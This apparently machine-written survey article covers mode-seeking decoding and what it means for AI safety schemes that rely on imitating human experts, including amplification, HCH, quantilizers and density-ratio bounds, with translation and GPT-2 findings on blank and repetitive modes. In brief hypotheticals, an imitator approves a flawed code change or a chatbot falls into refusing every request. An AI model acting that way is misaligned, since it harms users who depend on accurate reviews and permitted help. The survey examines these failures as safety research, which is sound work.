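# Mode-seeking decoding and the imitation of human experts by predictive models

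## How a model of an expert is turned into an answer

Mode-seeking decoding is a family of methods for generating text from a language model by looking for the most probable output, or something close to it. The model supplies probabilities for what might come next, and a separate decoding rule turns those probabilities into text. The choice of rule matters a good deal when the model is an imitator, meaning that it is trained to predict what a human expert would say and then used in the expert's place. Several proposals for building safe AI rely on imitators, because a system that answers like a careful person should be about as safe as that person. But the most probable reply can be quite unlike the replies the expert usually gives. It is often short, bland or repetitive, and sometimes empty. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much it matters.

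Imitating people is fairly common in machine learning. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, even if few engineers describe their work that way.

### The probability of a whole reply

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually some tens of thousands of them. An autoregressive model, the usual kind, takes the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole reply follows by multiplication. For a question x and a reply y made of the tokens y₁ to y_T:

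p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If three tokens have the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the reply's probability is their product, 0.36. No factor exceeds 1, so adding tokens can never raise the product, and long replies have tiny probabilities even when every word is a natural choice. A special end token closes every reply, so the model also predicts length, and a blank reply is one where the end token comes first.

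Training rewards the model for giving accurate probabilities, not for favouring the most probable answer. The model learns by log loss, so its penalty at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes that this is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Suppose experts object to a certain kind of proposal 60% of the time and approve it otherwise. The model does best by giving these outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If it gave objection a probability near 1, it would incur a large penalty each time an expert approved. Aboulalaâ warns against the phrase "predict the next best word" because the model's output is the entire distribution, and picking one word from it is a separate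 decision with its own standard of success.

*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) gives the usual reason for seeking the most probable output. Training raises the probability of the sequences in the training set, so it seems natural to search for the likeliest sequence when using the model. This is sensible if the only aim is to match the expert's exact words as often as possible, but hardly anyone consults an expert with that aim.

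### A code review

For example, an engineer asks an expert whether a change to a program is safe. An imitator of the expert predicts the following replies, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Reply | Number of wordings | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| "Looks good" | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Detailed, flags a flaw | 60 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Detailed, approves | 20 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

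The mode, the single most probable complete output, is "Looks good". Yet the model gives 60% of its probability to replies that flag a flaw, and only 32% to approvals of any kind. No warning is the mode because the 60% is split among sixty wordings, while the curt approval has only one. So the mode here reflects how the expert phrases things more than what the expert thinks of the code.

### Decoding rules

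Trying to output the mode is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. In their survey of generation methods, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) trace the name to viewing p(y | x) as a posterior distribution over outputs, given the input.

Exact search finds the true mode. Once it has found a complete reply, it can discard any unfinished reply whose probability is already lower, which can rule out much of the space. For example, if it has found "Looks good" at 0.12, it can drop an unfinished sentence at 0.05, because adding words never raises a reply's probability. But such shortcuts are not guaranteed to suffice. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that finding the mode is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. From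 a logical formula, they construct a model that writes a random string of zeros and ones, one digit for each variable. If those values make the formula true, the model ends the reply there. Otherwise it adds one more random symbol, which halves the probability of the complete reply. A program that could always find the mode could therefore also determine whether any values make the formula true. The result concerns the worst case, so exact search may still work for particular models and short replies.

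Greedy decoding takes much less computation. It appends the most probable next token and repeats. It may not find the mode, as the code review example shows. If all sixty warnings begin with "There" and all twenty detailed approvals begin with "This", the first token is "There" with probability 0.60, "This" with 0.20, "Looks" with 0.12 and the end token with 0.08. Greedy decoding picks "There" and so produces one of the sixty warnings, each with a probability of 0.01, although the reply beginning with "Looks" is twelve times as probable. This miss is lucky, since the engineer hears about the flaw. If every detailed wording had started with a different word, "Looks" would have been the most likely first token and greedy decoding would have produced an approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more harmful version of the same weakness, where greedy decoding passes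 over an unlikely early token that would have led to a better complete output.

Beam search is a compromise between greedy decoding and exact search. It keeps a fixed number of unfinished replies, extends each by every possible token, and retains the most probable results. In the code review example, a search that keeps two replies would start with "There" and "This" and still drop "Looks". If it kept three, "Looks" would survive the first step and the search might find the mode.

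Because the raw score favours short replies, many versions of beam search divide the log-probability by the reply's length, or by a power of the length. This can change which reply scores highest. "Looks good", counted as three tokens with the end token, has a log-probability of −2.12, or −0.71 per token. A detailed reply of forty tokens has −4.61, or −0.12 per token, so it now scores higher. All eighty detailed replies have the same probability, so a search that scored them this way would choose the longest, whether that reply flagged the flaw or approved.

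Temperature adjusts how strongly a decoding rule favours probable tokens. The rule raises every next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, values above 1 flatten it, and as T approaches 0 the procedure becomes greedy decoding. Low temperature is a mode-seeking method, though it acts on tokens and only indirectly on replies. For the openings above, T = 0.5 raises "There" from 0.60 to about 0.86 and cuts "Looks" from 0.12 to about 0.03. Applying the same formula to whole replies would instead favour "Looks good", raising it to 0.50 and reducing the combined probability of the sixty warnings to about 0.21.

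Ancestral sampling draws each token at random with exactly the probability the model gives it after the preceding tokens, and stops at the end token. It does not search for probable text. By the product rule, every complete reply appears with exactly its probability p(y | x). Out of a hundred code reviews, about sixty would flag the flaw, twelve would read "Looks good" and eight would be blank. Pachet and Roy contrast this method, which reproduces the global distribution perfectly while ignoring global structure, with the search for the most probable reply, which is intractable in the worst case. Ancestral sampling also reproduces the model's errors. Welleck and colleagues report that the sampled text can become incoherent when the model gives too much probability to very unlikely tokens.

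According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems largely no longer use beam search as of 2026. Greedy decoding and low temperatures remain common, so decoding still tends towards the mode, but mostly in this milder form.

### Schemes that rely on imitated experts

The simplest such scheme is the copycat, an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Christiano describes it in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. To make sense of a person being "in the AI's situation", Christiano imagines the user operating the system by remote control, so that human and machine produce outputs in the same format. The copycat is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out elaborate schemes for seizing power unless the user was inclined to them. Christiano rejects this plain form of the idea because a machine that can't match its user exactly may imitate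 best by copying the user's failures. Even for a perfect predictor, the slogan doesn't specify how often the copycat should do each thing. The expert in the code review sometimes writes "Looks good", so a copycat that always wrote it would never do anything the expert wouldn't do, but it would write it about eight times as often as the expert does.

A different approach starts with a model that predicts all kinds of text and steers it towards a good author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the world as seen through a "camera", meaning the whole process that gathers text from the internet into a training set. On this view, a prompt is evidence that a certain text exists, and the model infers what kind of world and what kind of author would have produced it. Hubinger and colleagues propose choosing prompts whose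 most likely source is a capable human doing useful work, such as safety research. They consider it highly unsafe to have the model predict the output of another AI system, because that system may itself be dangerous.

Their demonstration shows how much a model's output depends on both the prompt and the decoding method. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it replied that there was unfortunately no single solution. When they added the words "ARC Technical Report", naming a research organisation, the model wrote the opening of a report that purported to present one. The team concedes that this does not show whether the text was the model's best attempt. They also ran the prompts at temperature zero, which is greedy decoding, although they describe conditioning as a way to sample from the worlds in which the prompt exists. Each output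 is therefore one greedy continuation, and it shows little about the range of reports that sampling could have produced. With an older model that had only been pre-trained, they found it hard to get sensible text at temperature zero, because it tended to repeat itself and recite memorised passages.

Both schemes are limited by what the imitated person can do. Amplification attempts to exceed this limit by having a person split a hard question into easier ones, give these to copies of a model, and combine the answers. Distillation then trains a fast model to reproduce the output of this slow process, and copies of the improved model answer the easier questions in the next round.

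Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a working version with two models. The assistant, X, answers questions. The other model, H′, is an imitator of the human H, and learns to predict which subquestions H asks and what final answer H gives after reading X's subanswers. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers sample questions with help from X, and the system records every decision H makes.
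2. H′ trains on those records.
3. H′ takes H's place and, again with X's help, answers many more questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

At the start, X answers at random, so H has to work out the answers alone. X then learns the simple answers, which H can use to answer slightly harder questions. X learns those answers too, and the process repeats with harder questions. In a code review, the imitated expert might ask separately what the change does to the login page and whether old data stays readable, and then write a verdict.

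Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph. X learned them nearly as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. The method needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training used tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human, so the experiment did not test whether people can divide up messy real questions. It also did not test a language model's imitation of a person. Such an imitation needs a decoding rule to turn H′ into subquestions and verdicts, and a poor choice of rule would affect later answers as well.

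*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls the version based on pure imitation "imitative amplification". If M is the model, Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M, and training repeatedly moves M towards Amp(M). With a perfect predictor and unlimited training, the process would converge to HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is a human who can consult copies of the same human, who can consult further copies, in a tree without a fixed depth. The tree is useful only if the questions get smaller at deeper levels. If every copy passed its question along unchanged, nobody would answer it, and the definition of HCH would not determine a single result.

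### The density ratio

All these schemes depend on the person being imitated for their safety. A decoding rule can weaken the connection between the person's safety and the scheme's, and the density ratio is a measure of how much. If P(y) is the probability of the output y under the imitated distribution, and Q(y) is the probability that the decoding rule produces y, then the density ratio is Q(y) / P(y), or how many times as likely the output is under the rule as under the imitated distribution.

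Now let h(y) be the harm that output y would do, with h(y) never below zero. If the ratio is at most r for every output, then Q(y) ≤ r P(y) everywhere, and so

expected harm under Q = Σ Q(y) h(y) ≤ r × Σ P(y) h(y) = r × expected harm under P.

The bound is attractive for safety work because it does not require knowing which outputs are harmful, and harmful outputs are often ones nobody anticipated.

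With ancestral sampling from the model, Q equals P and the ratio is 1. A rule that always returns the mode gives it probability 1, so its largest ratio is 1/p(mode). In the code review this is 1/0.12, or about 8.3. Suppose the flaw is real and every approval does one unit of harm. Sampling then does 0.32 units of harm on average and always returning the mode does 1, which is about three times as much and well within the bound. If only the words "Looks good" did harm, for example by triggering an automatic release, sampling would do 0.12 units on average and always returning the mode would still do 1, which reaches the bound exactly.

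Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the same inequality in work on quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some trusted distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take, and picks at random from the top few per cent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that choosing from the top tenth leads to an expected loss at most ten times that of following the trusted distribution. Here r is 10, because keeping only a tenth of the probability makes each remaining action ten times as likely.

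The bound cannot be tightened without knowing more about the harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the converse, also due to Taylor. If all one knows is the average harm of the demonstrations, then for any strategy, some pattern of harm consistent with that average reaches the limit set by the strategy's largest ratio. If a strategy sometimes takes an action the demonstrators never take, its expected harm has no limit. The bound also depends on h(y) never being negative. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be arbitrarily large, no strategy except exact imitation has any guarantee. Large benefits in some outputs could offset large harms in others, so a good average would no longer show that the harms were small.

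The ratio grows very quickly with the length of the text. Aboulalaâ considers a model whose leading token has a probability of 0.45 at every step. After seven steps, the greedy path has a probability of about 0.0037 and a density ratio of about 270. After a hundred steps, the ratio is about 5 × 10³⁴. Even a model that gives its leading token a probability of 0.99 at every step has a ratio of about 150 after 500 tokens.

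A large ratio permits great harm but does not imply it. When greedy decoding returned one of the sixty warnings in the code review, it gave the right verdict, even though its ratio was 100 and the mode's was 8.3. The ratios are smaller when replies are grouped by what they tell the engineer. Warnings as a group have probability 0.60, so always warning has a ratio of about 1.7, while always approving has a ratio of about 3.1. The grouped ratio is the relevant one only if the verdict is all that matters. If the exact wording can do damage, as it can in program code or in instructions to another machine, the ungrouped ratio applies.

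The measure also compares the decoding rule with the model's prediction, which may differ from the real expert's behavior. If the model makes some output up to s times likelier than the expert does, the two factors multiply, and the overall bound becomes r × s. Limiting the model's error is a separate problem. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a cautious learner that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator for help. That learner has a proven upper limit on the chance of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge.

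## The case that the most probable answer is not an expert's answer

A high density ratio does no harm if the mode is a good answer. Many researchers who study text generation think the mode often isn't a good answer. They also think a more accurate model would not necessarily fix this, because even a model that predicted an expert perfectly could have a mode that the expert almost never produces.

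In the code review, "Looks good" was the mode, at 12% of the expert's replies, because the detailed replies were worded in many different ways. A mode can be far rarer than that. Suppose the expert types "Looks good" once in a thousand reviews and otherwise writes a detailed reply, using any of a million equally likely wordings. Each detailed wording then has a probability of just under one in a billion times a thousand, or one in a million, so "Looks good" is still the mode, being about a thousand times as probable as any of them. An imitator that always returned its mode would reply "Looks good" to every review, though the expert does so only once in a thousand.

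### A biased coin

This can also happen when all outputs have the same length. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is the likelier result on every flip. The probability of that sequence is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. A machine that made 100 flips every second for the age of the universe would almost certainly never produce it.

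Any particular run with 60 heads and 40 tails is even less probable, at 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰. All heads is about eleven million times as likely. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ runs with exactly 60 heads, and together they have a probability of about 8%. Runs with between 50 and 70 heads have a combined probability of about 97%.

Suppose a model predicts 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and its probabilities are exactly right. Greedy decoding and beam search of any width both return all heads. They always produce a sequence that the coin produces about once in 1.5 × 10²² runs, so the density ratio of that output is about 1.5 × 10²². Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 gives about 69 heads on average, but the real coin gives at least 69 heads in only about 4% of runs. Ancestral sampling gives about 60 on average, as the coin does.

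Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Someone paid for each correct guess over 100 flips should guess heads every time, and would expect to be right 60 times, against 52 for someone who guessed heads at random 60% of the time. But a list of 100 heads imitates the coin poorly, because the coin would land tails about 40 times.

Unlike coin flips, an expert's words depend on one another. This may even strengthen the argument, since the less predictable words in a review often carry its content. A reviewer who finds a flaw has to name a particular function or line, which a reader could rarely have guessed.

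### The typical set

In information theory, the runs that the coin actually produces are called the typical set. The surprisal of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the base is 2. Heads has a surprisal of 0.74 bits and tails 1.32. The entropy is the expected surprisal, here 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or about 0.97 bits per flip. The typical set contains every run whose average surprisal per flip is within some small margin of the entropy. With a margin of 0.06 bits, it contains exactly the runs with 50 to 70 heads. A run of all heads averages 0.74 bits, so it falls well outside. For any fixed margin, the typical set contains nearly all of the probability once the runs are long enough.

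That result, the asymptotic equipartition property, is simplest for independent flips. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove a version for language models, where each token depends on the ones before it. The average surprisal of a long text sampled from the model will almost certainly be close to the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions over that text. Texts with average surprisal clearly below that average entropy are "over-typical", like a run of all heads from the coin.

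Their tests included Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. An excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* was over-typical, evidently because the model had memorised it. The model gave each correct next token a probability of about 99%. Yet Mudireddy and colleagues point out that a random sample would be expected to depart from the book after about a hundred tokens.

Typical text need not be good text. Some of the long samples in these tests satisfied the theorem even though they were ungrammatical and repetitive. The measure would also miss a model stuck in a loop. When the model gives almost all the probability to one next token at each step, surprisal and entropy are both near zero, so they match.

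Comparing a reply's surprisal with the entropy of the whole distribution over replies can be more informative. In the original code review, this entropy, which is the average surprisal of the expert's replies, is about 6.0 bits. Each detailed reply has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, a blank reply has 3.6, and "Looks good" has 3.1. The mode, "Looks good", is again much less surprising than the expert's replies are on average.

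### Wider beams in translation

Much of the early evidence that this matters in practice came from machine translation. Researchers could score each output against a human translation, usually with BLEU, which measures overlapping words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 100 and penalises translations that are too short. In the older statistical systems, a wider beam typically gave more probable and better translations, although the gains shrank as the beam grew.

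Neural systems behaved differently in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017), which varied the beam size for eight language pairs using systems from the University of Edinburgh. In almost every case, quality rose at first and then fell as the beam widened. The best beam size was between 4 (Czech to English) and about 30 (English to Romanian). Quality fell mainly because wider beams gave shorter translations. Dividing the score by the translation's length raised the best achievable quality for five of the eight pairs. The best beam sizes were then mostly between 30 and 50, but quality still fell beyond them.

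*Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) reports the same pattern. A well-tuned beam gained more than one BLEU point over greedy decoding, but very large beams scored lower. Moderate search therefore helps in translation, and any account of the mode's defects has to allow for that. The decline with large beams is called the "beam search curse", and *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists it among beam search's known limits.

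### Exact search and blank translations

A bad translation can come from a search error, where the decoder fails to find the most probable output, or from a model error, where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) observes that it was natural to suspect search errors, because beam search examines very few of the possible translations. If search errors were the cause, a perfect search should have improved the results.

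Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search algorithm that finds a translation model's most probable output. It uses the score of a beam search result to discard many unfinished translations early, but it is still too slow for everyday use. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences with a standard English–German model.

| Decoding | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Blank outputs |
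|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the model's most probable translation, or mode, was blank. Beam search worked well because it usually failed to find the mode, and even a beam of 100 missed it for 53.6% of sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded, with some dissatisfaction, that neural translation needed "just the right amount of beam search errors". Three other models had blank modes for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences, and the best performer of the three had the fewest.

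A blank translation can be the most probable output even when its probability is very low. Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 0.001 at the first position, and the best real translation has 40 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. That translation has a probability of about 0.00013, so the blank is more than seven times as probable. If the translation had 20 tokens, its probability would be about 0.012, far higher than the blank's. Stahlberg and Byrne's results fit this pattern, since the mode was blank for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

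They then tried to rule out empty translations by requiring each translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source. Many of the results were between 0.3 and 0.5 times as long as the source, so the bias towards short outputs remained. But when they fixed the length at that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9, slightly above beam search at 37.0, so the most probable translation of the right length was a good one. This result covers only the 48.3% of sentences for which the slower constrained searches finished in time, and these were probably the easier ones, but it suggests that the main defect of the most probable translation was its length.

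### Sampling from translation models

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model for the empty translations. Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the decision to output the most probable translation is at least as much to blame. A model's most probable translation can be short even if most of its probability is on longer ones, just as all heads can be the most probable sequence from a coin that sometimes lands tails. Finding out what the model's translations are typically like requires sampling from it.

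They trained models to translate German, Sinhala and Nepali to and from English, using about 5.9 million sentence pairs for German and far fewer for the other two. Then, on sentences not used in training, they compared human translations, ancestral samples and beam search outputs by length, the frequency of words and adjacent word pairs, and some features of word order. In most cases, the samples were reasonably close to the human translations. Beam search outputs differed more from them on nearly every measure and were usually too short.

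Eikema and Aziz also drew 1,000 samples for every sentence to see how the models spread their probability. On the held-back sentences, the distinct translations in these samples covered 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, the German models covered 7% to 9%, and the Sinhala and Nepali models under 1%. For many test sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. Blank translations appeared for 2.8% to 33.3% of the test sentences, and for those sentences they appeared only about 1.2 times per 1,000 samples. So blanks were rare under the models, even though earlier work suggests they were often the mode.

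The case is weaker for the output of beam search. On the held-back sentences, the beam search translation appeared among the 1,000 samples for 54.3% to 92.2% of inputs, so it is hard to say that the model almost never produces it. The figure was 44% to 49% on the German test sets and only 5% to 8% for Sinhala and Nepali. Eikema and Aziz call the mode "essentially arbitrary", which seems fair where the model is very uncertain and less fair where the input resembles its training data.

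Beam search also gave better translations than a single sample. On METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, beam search averaged 29.4 against 25.9 on the held-back sentences, and 28.6 against 22.4 on the test sets. Eikema and Aziz did not expect otherwise. They sampled to examine the model and did not recommend returning one random draw. When they used the human translation to pick the best of 30 samples, the averages rose to 34.8 and 32.0. Good translations were therefore common enough to find among 30 samples, but a real system would need another way to recognise them.

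### Repetition in stories

Mode-seeking fails more visibly in stories and articles, which can continue in many more ways than a translation, whose content is limited by the source sentence. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, the openings of web documents and had it generate 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. In one example, about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the beam search continuation repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

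They compared these texts with human writing by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 12 means the text is about as unpredictable as if each token were picked at random from 12 equally likely ones. They also counted how many texts ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Text | Perplexity | Ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
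| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, size 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Ancestral sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

The model assigned much higher probability to the beam search texts than to human writing, so beam search had not simply missed a more probable text that read like human prose. Holtzman and colleagues also plotted token probabilities along individual passages. In human writing, the probability repeatedly dropped at unexpected words, while in the beam search text it stayed high.

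Holtzman and colleagues suggest that avoiding the most predictable wording is a basic property of human language. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people try to be informative when they talk, so they avoid stating the obvious. Choosing the most predictable word each time goes against this habit. Holtzman and colleagues therefore doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem. This is still a conjecture, and it explains bland text better than repetitive loops, since bland writers don't normally repeat the same phrase over and over.

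The loops appear to come from a feedback effect. When Holtzman and colleagues repeated "I don't know" in the model's input, the probability of the phrase rose with every repetition. The same happened with most other phrases they tried, including random ones. Each repetition is evidence that the text is repetitive, so predicting another can be reasonable. A person who saw the same line fifty times would also expect a fifty-first, though a person writing the text would rarely have produced the first few repetitions.

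The writer Gwern Branwen sees this as a serious problem for any system that plans by searching for likely text. If likelihood is the score, a deep enough search ends in repetition, so extra computing power eventually makes the answer worse instead of better. Branwen also asks what the probabilities can mean if we can't use them to rank texts.

The perplexities above suggest that even a search over complete texts would not avoid the loop, although starting one requires an unlikely first step. At those average rates, each token of human text carries about 3.6 bits of surprisal and each token of beam search text about 0.6. If entering a loop required a one-in-a-million step, which adds 20 bits, the loop's lower surprisal would offset it in about seven tokens. The coin example suggests an answer to Branwen's question about meaning. A probability measures how often to expect an output, and it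 can be accurate even when it is useless as a measure of quality.

With a beam width of 64 or more, GPT-2 Large and the larger GPT-2 XL also produced blank replies, stopping immediately after the prompt. Somewhat narrower beams reduced repetition, but largely because the texts were shorter.

### Ratings by human readers

Length can't fully explain the problem, because quality also falls at high probabilities when all the texts are equally long. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), 146 paid raters judged 100 GPT-2 continuations, each 30 tokens long, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap. For instance, after an opening about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a sensible continuation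 had a log-probability of −74, while one that mostly repeated the opening had −14.

The trap is easy to miss when sampling. For one prompt, 99.5% of samples were below the turning point. But the turning point was an average over many prompts, and for some others nearly half of the samples were above it. A decoder that favoured probable texts but rejected any above this point did worse than every other method the team tested. There is no single probability at which text goes bad, and one reason for the poor result may be that the cut-off discarded good text when the prompt had a predictable continuation.

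Zhang and colleagues note that "I don't know" is a reasonable and common reply, but a chatbot that gave it on every turn would be a very poor conversationalist. Each reply on its own could have come from a person, so the chatbot would still satisfy the copycat slogan.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, try to explain why ratings rise and then fall as text becomes more probable. They reason that text is hard to follow when it carries too much information and dull when it carries too little. They therefore predict that human-like text will have a total surprisal close to the entropy of the distribution over texts, as typical runs of the coin do. They tested this on short stories and news summaries, using several decoding methods and five raters per text, and estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 samples.

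The best-rated stories and the human ones had information content close to the model's entropy, while most of the worst-rated stories fell far below it. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated significantly higher than those outside. The pattern also held per token, so length alone doesn't explain it. Meister and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and note that the formal theory of typical sets doesn't strictly apply to the usual language models.

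Another reason for caution is that the texts came from different decoding methods, which differ in more than surprisal. Zhang and colleagues paired texts that had the same total probability but came from different decoders, and raters clearly favoured those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 over those from ancestral sampling. Something besides total probability must have affected the ratings. The raters in both studies were also judging how the text read. A fluent code review can still approve a dangerous change, so the raters' scores are weak evidence of whether an imitated expert would reach the right verdict.

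### Errors in the model

These findings are strong evidence against exact search and very wide beams, and against greedy decoding for long open-ended text. They are much weaker evidence about whether the model's probabilities are accurate. A competent translator would practically never return a blank page, so even a probability of 0.001 is presumably an error. But that error adds only about 0.0014 bits per sentence to the log loss used in training, so training does little to remove it. A decoder that looks for the mode can turn this small error into a blank answer every time. Stahlberg and Byrne were therefore right that the model had a fault, but it mattered because of the decoder, as Eikema and Aziz argued.

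Other model errors show up in samples but not in the mode. If GPT-2 had matched human writers exactly, its samples would have had the same perplexity as human text, but they had a perplexity of 22.73, against 12.38 for human text. Holtzman and colleagues trace this to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together receive too much probability. Once the model samples one of them, it has to continue from text that no person would have written. They recommend nucleus sampling, which excludes these tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' larger comparison of decoding methods, raters also ranked plain ancestral sampling last. The argument against the mode therefore doesn't establish that a raw sample is a good substitute for an expert.

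Eikema and Aziz's more favourable result does not settle the matter either. Their samples resembled human translations in length, vocabulary and some features of word order, but a translation can do all of this and still get the meaning wrong. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) proposes a broader test of translation models that evaluates both a set of top-ranked outputs, found by exact search, and random samples.

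Nobody knows the true distribution of a single expert's replies, so none of these experiments could compare a model with it. The coin example proves that a perfect model can have an unrepresentative mode, but blanks and loops may have a different cause. Some researchers attribute them to faulty examples in the training data.

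## The case that bad modes come from mixed training data and can be avoided

A model that learned its training data perfectly would also learn the faults in it, at the rate they occur. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that these faults can give even a perfect model a bad mode, even when they are extremely rare. Good replies divide their probability among many wordings, but a blank reply has only one form, so it can be more probable than any single good reply, as "Looks good" was in the code review.

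Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), uses the analogy of a television whose signal drops out once in every 1,000 frames, leaving the screen black. If the programme could continue in more than 1,000 equally likely ways, a black screen is the most probable next frame. A perfect predictor that always showed the most probable next frame would therefore show only black.

### How little contamination is enough

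Suppose a share e of the replies in the training data is blank. Good replies make up the remaining 1 − e, and they have 2ᴴ equally likely wordings. H is then the entropy of the good replies in bits, or the number of yes-or-no choices that go into wording one. Each wording has a probability of (1 − e) / 2ᴴ, so the blank is the mode when

e > (1 − e) / 2ᴴ, which is the same as e > 1 / (1 + 2ᴴ).

If H is 40, then 2ᴴ is about 1.1 trillion, and a blank rate of one in a trillion is enough. Human writing carried about 3.6 bits per token in the GPT-2 tests, so a reply of about eleven tokens would reach 40 bits. Ancestral sampling from this perfect model would return a blank about once in a trillion replies, while exact search would return one every time, with a density ratio of about a trillion.

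Yoshida and colleagues consider a case with ten equally likely bad replies. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, a bad reply becomes the mode only if more than a third of the data is bad. For a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, the threshold is about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data.

Real wordings are not equally likely, which raises the threshold, because the blank has to be more probable than the most probable good reply. If the good outputs were the 100 flips of the 60% coin, the run of all heads would raise the threshold by a factor of about eleven million, but only to 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Stock phrases raise it more. In the code review, 8% of replies are blank, but "Looks good" is still the mode with 12%. If the expert never wrote "Looks good", the blank would only have to be more probable than each of the eighty detailed wordings, and any blank rate above 1/81, or about 1.2%, would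 make it the mode.

### Blanks, copies and refusals

Some widely used data is far more contaminated than this. Yoshida examined Europarl, a collection of translated proceedings from the European Parliament. About 0.39% of its 1.9 million German–English entries, or one in 2⁸, pair a German text with a blank English one, which makes the blank the most common English text in the collection. A blank should therefore be the most likely output whenever a translation involves more than about eight yes-or-no choices.

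Developers can delete blank translations from the training data, but truncated ones are harder to find. In one Europarl pair, a German clause about how a song's lyrics continue is translated only as "And". A model trained on such pairs might reasonably still give blank translations a small probability. Yoshida asks what odds a reader of such data would accept on a bet that the test set contains no blanks. Few people would stake $1,000 to win $1, so they too give a blank some probability.

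Yoshida also cites an experiment by Ott and colleagues (2018), who added training examples whose translations merely copied the source sentence. When these made up 1% of the data, beam search with a width of 20 lost 3.3 BLEU points.

The same problem can arise without faulty data when a model imitates an expert. Experts sometimes say "no comment", and tend to say it in the same few words. If a reviewer does this once in 10,000 reviews, and wording an ordinary review takes fourteen yes-or-no choices, "no comment" can be the mode. Deleting these replies from the data would make the imitation less accurate, because the expert does give them. Yoshida makes a similar point about chatbots, whose refusals vary so little that one could be the mode even if the model assigned only a 1% probability to refusal being the right response.

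### Exact modes of larger models

Earlier exact searches used fairly small translation models. Yoshida and colleagues extended the method to LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter Meta model from 2023, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained further to follow instructions.

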